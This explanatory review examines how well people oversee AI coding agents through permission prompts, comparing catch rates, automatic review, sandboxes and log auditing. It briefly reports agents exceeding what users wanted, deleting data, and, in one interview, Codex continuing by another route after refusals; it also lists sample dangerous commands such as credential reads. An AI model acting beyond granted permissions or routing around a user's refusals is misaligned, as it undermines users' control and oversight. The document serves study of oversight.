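If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer refuses 3% of safe commands, they approve 96.9% of prompts if they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% if they catch none. An approval rate of 97% is therefore almost useless for measuring how many dangerous commands people catch. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that people wanted to refuse.

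The rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands by June 2026. Zhong and colleagues report that some users choose bypass mode because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

One comparison from Anthropic does suggest inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. They evidently read many of the plans. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so even careful readers would probably reject more plans than commands.

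One way to test whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant a dangerous command and see whether they refuse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this method because missing a planted error is direct evidence of poor attention. The other warning signs it lists are less direct, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

### One dangerous command in each session

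Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

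The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or automatic review could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than automatic review did alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that automatic review blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion mattered most. The 5% comes from only six refusals.

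Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share blocked by automatic review stayed the same throughout. The drop in refusals looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts first may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

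Each person got only one planted command, so the test also can't distinguish between two explanations of the 13.6%: about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or every tester reads about one prompt in seven.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made automatic review the default. The post doesn't list the commands used in the test, so outsiders can't check how dangerous they looked. It also omits how many safe commands the testers refused. A reviewer can reach any catch rate by refusing enough commands, so a full comparison needs both numbers.

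The testers' catch rate may have been lower because they were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some testers may have read the command, decided that it couldn't hurt anyone and approved it.

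Other features of the test should have made the command easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, the command was plainly dangerous, and it had replaced the agent's own command, so it probably didn't fit the task. An agent's real mistakes are often less obvious. 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for people working on their own projects, but they would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as the testers were to match the automatic reviewer's 89%.

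Automatic review also does less well on subtler cases. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewing model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic wrote then that automatic review was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, though the August test suggests that few people do.

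Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. But users had chosen their own settings, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Their sessions could then contain more harm however carefully they read the prompts.

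### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People catch far more threats when they are looking for danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. On average, players caught about 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

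The conditions were much more favourable. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew their job was to spot them. Many had probably found the game through Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so they may also have known more about security than most users.

Players paid for this vigilance by refusing many safe commands. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% managed it while refusing no more than one safe command in five. Players refused `rm -rf dist/`, a common way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. They refused this command 43% of the time:

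```
kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)
```

This command stops whatever program is using port 3000. The shell first runs `lsof`, the part in brackets, and `-t` makes it print only the process ID, which `kill` then uses. A reviewer who knows what `lsof` does can see why an agent might need this command, though they should still check which program it would stop. Knowing the tool helps a reviewer approve safe commands as well as refuse dangerous ones.

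Nobody could work with an agent for long while refusing a fifth of its safe commands. If one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, that person would refuse about 200 safe commands for each dangerous one.

The kind of threat made a large difference:

| Kind of threat | Example | Players missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /` | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
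| Sending data out or running outside code | `curl` to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs a stored script that sent data to an outside server, and the script's text appeared in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Across the game's three threats of this kind, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

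Players who were looking for threats missed about 12% of the obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's testers, who had no particular reason to look, missed 86% of the commands that Anthropic considered plainly dangerous. The two groups saw different commands, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the testers' approvals were not due to ignorance and that many people could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

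For some commands, the right answer depends on the user. Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a file of shell settings, 46% of the time. Some developers keep API keys in that file, and others keep nothing secret there. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who judged whether 125 agent actions were risky. Their score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the misses in any such test will be honest disagreements about risk.

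### Everyday actions in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions when the task was to organise a trip. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They denied 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required, taking about eight seconds per decision.

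The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including any recipient or amount of money, so nobody had to interpret a command. Some of the seven actions were also worse than others. Of these 34 people, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Another 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67%. Their rules had already settled some cases, so this group saw a different selection of prompts from the others.

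| Test | Reviewers | Share of prompts to refuse | What the reviewers knew | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | That it was an evaluation | 13.6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | That they had to spot threats | About 66% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | That the study concerned an AI assistant | 59.6% |

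People were least likely to catch the dangerous prompt where it was rarest. The tests differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the reason, but older research on warnings and automation gives reason to expect that people miss dangerous prompts more often when they are rare.

### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something as it repeats, and it happens quickly with on-screen messages. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

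In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) looked for habituation in the brain. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs while a scanner measured their brain activity. Each image appeared six times, in random order, for three seconds at a time. Activity in areas that process images kept falling over the six exposures. In two other areas it rose, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people's minds were wandering.

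Some brain areas responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots, so people did register that warnings were different. But the response to warnings faded at a similar rate. People apparently habituate to messages about danger much as they do to other images.

The participants only said whether each image was common in their experience and made no security decisions. The experiment therefore shows that their response faded, but not whether they would have clicked "yes". The images were also identical each time, while permission prompts contain different commands, so a new command might renew a user's attention.

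Habituation can spread to new messages. *When information security depends on font size* cites research in which experience with familiar notifications reduced attention to new ones that looked similar. A harness typically shows a dangerous command in the same box, with the same buttons, as the hundreds of safe ones before it. Only a few characters differ, and a habituated user may not read them.

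### Watching for something rare

After 500 harmless commands, a user can also reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, so reading it feels like wasted effort. Approving a safe command unread has the same result as reading it first, so every session that ends well seems to confirm that reading was unnecessary. In Wauters's game, by contrast, players lost points for a mistake and the screen froze for a few seconds. Their miss rates fell over the first few commands, then rose again towards the end, perhaps because they were tired or running out of time.

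The problem predates coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching the failures that remain. A more reliable agent could therefore make its user less likely to notice each mistake it still makes.

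People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as people using an agent normally are. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect what it had built.

Other participants kept prompting, approving actions and asking for repairs without thinking about the content. They checked only whether the agent had finished, whether the output looked plausible or whether the application ran. These checks can reveal a broken program, but they can't reveal that a command uploaded a password, because the application would still run. Some participants didn't realise how little attention they were paying.

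Participants sometimes chose to pay less attention. They looked more closely when the stakes seemed high, and less closely when they had little time or little interest in the task. One mentioned falling behind other people who use AI. Choosing this way makes sense if users can tell beforehand which actions matter, but that is difficult with command prompts because users have to read a command to find out whether it matters.

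### Developers who review code but not commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to find out whether people who check an agent's code also check its actions. They asked how often each developer approved seven types of action without close review. For each type, between 21% and 36% said they did so often or very often, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. 64% approved at least one type without close review often or very often.

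About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A code reviewer can see the changed lines, take their time and come back later. A person answering a permission prompt has to predict, in the middle of another task, what a command will do, and its effects may never appear in the code. The survey offers some support for this explanation. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines, were less likely to let an agent run destructive commands or read secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

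Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone or disrupt operations, also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

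Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers have shifted their attention from approval prompts to watching the agent work, and 57% of the sample said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. The survey was done only once, so it can't show which habit came first.

These answers are also self-reported. The researchers discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Their question also didn't separate careless approvals from sensible ones. A developer who often approves `npm test` without close review may have read it carefully the first ten times. The result shows that two habits aren't related in the way one might expect, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands these developers approved.

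### How practitioners explain their approvals

Salerno and colleagues asked about permission prompts in both their interviews and their survey. The 107 survey respondents who received these questions answered as follows:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
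| They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more powers | 76.6% |
| They look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The answers overlap, and people probably overestimate their own care. The last two rows describe a sensible strategy for someone who can't study everything. But the strategy depends on noticing unusual requests, which habituation makes harder. It also fails for commands that look routine, such as the `npm run` scripts in Wauters's game.

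Only a quarter of the respondents said they focused on the command or the title of a request, while about a third checked which file it named. A file name is useful, but it doesn't show whether the command will read the file or delete it.

Interviewees also gave reasons that have little to do with habituation. One found it exhausting to read each request. Another said that checking defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third approved requests without much thought when in a rush to deliver. Such people may know that they aren't reading the requests. Their problem is a lack of time, which a more striking prompt wouldn't solve.

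Familiarity affected people in different ways. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, the opposite of the pattern in the survey by Wu and colleagues. Both accounts may be accurate, since an alarming story could make a person more careful for a while without outweighing the effect of months of harmless prompts. Neither study followed people over time to test this.

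Some interviewees paid less attention because they worked inside a sandbox. That is a better reason than habit, provided the sandbox keeps the agent away from whatever they want to protect. Approval rates don't show whether people are relying on a sandbox or have simply stopped reading.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Usage records support part of the idea that people move from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), compared with 5% for new users with around 10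 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight.

The same figures have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic gives itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction whatever the settings. Manual approval was the default when Anthropic collected the data, so new users may have used it only because they hadn't changed the settings yet. The most experienced users may also have differed from the others from the beginning. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

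The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the rate at which users intervene nearly doubles with experience, but only to 9% of turns. The number of sessions without any manual approval also doubles.

Most interruptions don't seem to concern danger. Anthropic lists five common reasons for interrupting an agent, and none of them is a risky command. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent mostly look for bad work. This may well improve the result, but a destructive command can finish before they notice it.

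## When a manual approval is worth its cost

Manual approval stops a command before it can do damage, but it also interrupts the user for commands that would have done none. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* + *v* > *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the command is harmful, *c* is the user's catch rate, *L* is the loss if a harmful command runs, *v* is the value of what the user learns by reading the command, and *t* is what the user loses by stopping. *L*, *v* and *t* need a common unit, such as minutes of someone's time.

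Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the user refuses a share *c* of harmful commands, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, a reduction of *p* × *c* × *L*. The burden of the prompt, *t*, includes the time spent reading the command. It also includes the agent's idle time until the user answers, the user's loss of focus on other work, and the effort of finding another way to do the job when the user refuses a safe command.

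This kind of calculation is older than coding agents. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites Horvitz, who used expected utility to decide when a program should offer its services.

### Three invented cases

The first command in this table is a test run the user has seen many times. The second, which the user has never seen, is the search for the program using port 3000. The third runs a file of instructions on a live database of customer orders. All the numbers are invented, and losses, benefits and costs are in minutes.

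| | Routine test run | Unfamiliar but harmless | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | `npm test` | `lsof -nP -i :3000` | `psql "$PROD_URL" -f change.sql` |
| *p* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| *c* | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| *L* | 600 | 600 | 6,000 |
| *p* × *c* × *L* | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 30 |
| *v* | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| *t* | 0.25 | 1 | 10 |
| Worth asking? | No | Yes, the first time | Yes |

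For the test run, the prompt takes 15 seconds and saves a small fraction of a second on average. It would save time overall only if more than one test run in 240 were harmful, so the estimate of *p* could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

The `lsof` prompt is worthwhile only because of what the user learns, and the table overstates that benefit. The command will also be in the session log, where the user can read it without holding up the agent, so *v* should count only what they would not have learned from the log, such as the benefit of predicting the output before it appears. If that is worth half a minute, the prompt is no longer worthwhile.

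In the ten minutes for the database change, the user can open `change.sql`, check which database the command will reach, and confirm that a backup exists. A user who clicks "yes" without looking has a catch rate of zero, so the prompt saves nothing, however large *L* is.

The formula also uses averages, which can mislead when a loss is ruinous. A small company that loses the only copy of its customers' data may go out of business before the time it saved by skipping other approvals makes up for the loss. It makes sense to require approval for commands that risk such a loss, even when the formula comes out slightly against it.

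### How much attention is worth paying

How often people catch a forbidden request depends partly on how long they look and what the prompt shows them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse requests from an office agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

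Each volunteer used one of four prompts, with 20 people per prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

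People spent 17 seconds more on the last prompt than on the first, and refused 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. By the formula, that extra time is worth spending when *p* × *L* is more than about 55 seconds. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the loss must exceed about 15 hours of work.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from adding a summary of the consequence could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone using a coding agent, and all four catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The result still suggests that a prompt showing only a command's text wastes some of the attention people give it. For a command like `cargo build`, where the danger is in a package the prompt doesn't show, even a careful reader's catch rate may be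 close to zero.

### What repetition changes

A user can learn what `lsof` does only once. The second time it appears, the approval prompt may be worth half a minute if they try to recall what the options mean. By the tenth time, they learn practically nothing from the prompt, but it still interrupts them for several seconds.

Repetition also lowers *c*, so each prompt can make later ones less effective. In Anthropic's test, the testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose the user's catch rate on the database change falls in the same proportion, from 50% to about 15%. The prompt then saves about 9 minutes instead of 30. The 50 routine prompts before it therefore add 21 minutes of expected loss, or 25 seconds each, more than the 15 seconds each took to answer. The example mixes invented numbers with a decline that may not be entirely due to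 fatigue, but it shows why evaluating each prompt separately underestimates the time lost to routine prompts.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* explores the same effect with a simulated reviewer and 125 agent actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of prompts, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each further prompt, until it reaches 20%. For a reviewer who begins to tire after 25 prompts, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best result came from asking about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, including those the reviewer never saw.

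Turan, who built the simulation, points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Turan had also labelled about two thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. Nearly all commands in ordinary work are safe, so the best share to ask about there is probably much smaller.

### Approving a plan instead of each command

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though people who ask for a plan may be more inclined to read it.

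Under the formula, manual approval is easier to justify for a plan than for a single command. One approval covers dozens of commands, so *t* is small for each. A wrong plan can waste the whole session, so *p* × *L* is larger than for a typical command. Users can also judge a plan without knowing the shell, because they know what they wanted.

Rejecting a plan also comes closer to ruling out an approach than refusing a single action does. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach.

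But a good plan can still lead to a bad command, as it did when Grigorev asked his agent to delete only the duplicate services. So after approving a plan, the user still needs to check the few commands that can't be undone.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions suggests that manual approval lets more harm through than automatic review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones.

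The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded their harm from 0, for a reversible change to the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. "Serious" meant a score of 7 or more, but Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

Users had chosen their own settings, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes production changes themselves. If careful users already did this at the time, serious accidents would be concentrated in the manual sessions even if reading the prompts had prevented many others.

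Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one setting seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 20 in each group contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. This could happen if, for example, the system also flagged attempts that automatic review had blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

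Some harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that ran without a prompt, because people had written rules to avoid being asked. In June, 5% of active users of the terminal version had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as `python`, which permit almost as much. Such broad rules apply under manual approval but not under automatic review, so they could explain part of the gap between the two.

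These figures are consistent with automatic review preventing more harm, but they can't show that it does. To test this, Anthropic would have to randomly assign the settings to people doing similar work.

### Approving, reviewing or writing rules in advance

Yan assigned people to different permission systems in an experiment with a simulated personal assistant and 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action, another wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never"), and another had automatic review, in which a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user.

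| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates a difference of 20 percentage points between writing rules and approving every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between writing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

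People mostly chose "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, so the rules rarely determined what the assistant did. For reading private data, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and none that the task needed, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". In 56 cases, a person chose "ask" for something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do. When the assistant asked, they approved it 24 times.

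The two-thirds figure leaves out actions that a rule had already settled, but the overall blocking rate counts all seven for everyone.

The assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited part of the rules group later to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. Among the 94 people recruited before that, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25 points less than those asked to approve every action, though it had only 16 members. Yan can't say why people approved more after writing rules. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already vetted the remaining requests.

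In automatic review, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to the user, and people then approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the task required. The outcome therefore depends as much on what happens after the model flags an action as on how often it flags one. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks the action and lets the agent look for another way, while Kiro's asks the user about uncertain cases.

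Removing eight of the 18 prompts didn't lead people to make better decisions on the other ten. They spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds in the group asked to approve every action, but refused slightly fewer of the unwanted actions. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts mean better decisions, although a session of 18 actions is too short to produce much fatigue, and the participants had no money or data of their own at stake. They felt in control under all three systems, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

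### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox lowers *L* for every command run inside it, whether or not anyone reads the command. If the agent can't reach the production database, it can't delete the orders, even if a prompt contains a mistake or a reviewer makes one.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, prefers this approach. When Claude Code first offered automatic review in March, he wrote that he still wanted his agents to run in a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections, because he trusted such limits far more than a model's judgement. By August, he accepted that automatic review was better than constant prompts, which he said would clearly not lead to safe behaviour, but noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He was also more worried about malicious instructions hidden in material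 the agent reads than about accidents, so he wanted a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Keeping an agent productive inside a sandbox is difficult. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability. Zhong and colleagues list a poorly fitted sandbox as one of the causes in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked necessary tests and builds. The harness then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off altogether. Even a sandbox that stays on doesn't protect the files inside it.

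Codex can combine a sandbox with an automatic reviewer for actions that would go outside it. In the sample from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that would have prompted the user. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way four times and asked the user three times. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial test examples of agents going too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

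### Holding changes back

Zhong and colleagues would let the agent run its commands but hold back the changes to the user's files until the user has reviewed them. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the files. When a command deletes or overwrites something, the agent sees the change but the original stays as it was. At the end, the user sees a list of everything added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes.

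Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user first. By default it doesn't ask about files inside the project, but if a command tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks about that file. The user can then make a rule for the file that applies to any program that tries to open it. A rule that allows a shell command doesn't cover other commands that have the same effect.

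Holding changes back makes many losses reversible, and it lets the user answer one question about the commands' effects instead of many about the commands themselves. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed 99% and 98% of the tasks, respectively. Codex, using its sandbox, also needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task.

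A program answered all the prompts in this evaluation, so it measured how often the system would interrupt someone but not whether people would notice damage in the final list. Noticing matters most when a harmful change looks like part of the job, as in the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the hidden damage and left the user as the last check. YoloFS also protects only files, so it can't hold back an email or a change to a database on another company's servers.

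Checking only at the end also has a drawback, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues observed eight people using office and web agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks by weighing time spent on them against time spent redoing work. In a test with 48 people, checks along the way reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

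The agents tested failed often, and the best interval between checks gets longer as agents make fewer mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo a failed step, so it is useful for catching wasted work but a poor guide to preventing irreversible harm. A user could hold changes back and check them at a few natural stopping points.

### When people still want to be asked

Some developers reject all of these substitutes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Salerno and colleagues don't report why, but other results suggest some reasons. Of all 115 respondents, 62.6% had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. When an agent proposes deleting something, one interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete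 it personally. An approval prompt also lets users apply knowledge the agent lacks, such as that `recent.txt` holds their notes.

Whether it makes sense to be asked every time depends largely on the catch rate, *c*. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the average loss is 600 minutes and each prompt takes 15 seconds to review. Someone who catches 80% of harmful commands saves an average of 29 seconds per prompt, which is more than the review takes. Someone who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, saves only 5 seconds, which is less. Under these assumptions, the break-even catch rate is about 42%. People who insist on seeing every command may well be unusually careful, but they would have to stay that careful through hundreds of harmless prompts, and few people have measured their own catch rate.

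Most of the companies' proposals leave a small share of decisions to the user. Giri and Raina argue that prompts "only add value when the decision is real". In a week of internal use at Amazon, Kiro's automatic review sent the user about 2% of the actions it examined. The user also decides on any action under an "always ask" rule. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar system that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built for Claude Code. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person received the sensitive ones as messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. Zhou dropped his system once Claude Code offered automatic review, which he now uses for everything he writes.

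Anthropic made automatic review the default because it did at least as well as manual approval on every measure the company tested. The company also reports that business customers who use automatic review produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), though busier teams may have adopted it sooner. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally. This is consistent with the default because such changes are rare enough for the user to spend ten minutes on each, and the possible loss is large enough to justify the time.

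A personal review adds little to automatic review unless the person checks things the reviewing model may be unable to, such as whether the backup can be restored and whether customers are using the database at that moment.

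## Reviewing commands after they have run

A user can learn from an agent's commands after they have run, for example by finding `lsof -nP -i :3000` in the session log a week later and looking up what it does. This doesn't replace reading commands before approving them, because a user can refuse a destructive command such as `rm -rf ~` only before it runs.

Reading the log after commands have run can't stop them, but it can help limit the damage. A user who finds that the agent printed a password can change it, even days later. If the agent deleted the only copy of a file, the log shows what happened but can't bring the file back. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit their agents' actions.

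### What the log contains

Claude Code logs each session to the user's machine as it works. According to Anthropic, the logs are stored as `.jsonl` files in `~/.claude/projects/`, sorted by project. Each line is a JSON object that records one thing, such as a message, a tool call or a result.

*Session Format*, a description of these files for programmers, explains that lines marked "assistant" hold what the model wrote, including its tool calls, while lines marked "user" hold the person's messages and the output of tools. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* explains that tool output is marked "user" because a conversation with the model alternates between two roles, and the harness has to return the output in the user's role. Each result includes the ID of the call that produced it, so a script can match commands with their output.

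One session can fill several files. When a conversation gets too long for the model's context, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction). According to *Claude Code session continuation* (2026), the conversation sometimes continues in a new file afterwards. Subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task, have their own files in a subfolder, as *Session management* shows.

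Reading the session log is more reliable than asking the agent what it ran. When a user resumes a session that has been compacted, the harness loads a summary in place of the earlier messages, so the exact commands from the first hour may be missing. Massey (2025), in *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, describes telling Claude Code to keep its own transcripts and giving up after it forgot or wrote summaries instead. The session log avoids this problem because the harness writes it, not the model.

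### What the screen hides

Claude Code collapses tool results on screen, and Anthropic says that clicking one shows its full output. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Ctrl+O opens a transcript viewer with the details of each tool call, and Ctrl+E shows everything in it. Typing `/` in the viewer searches the conversation, which Anthropic recommends for finding a command that Claude ran 400 messages ago.

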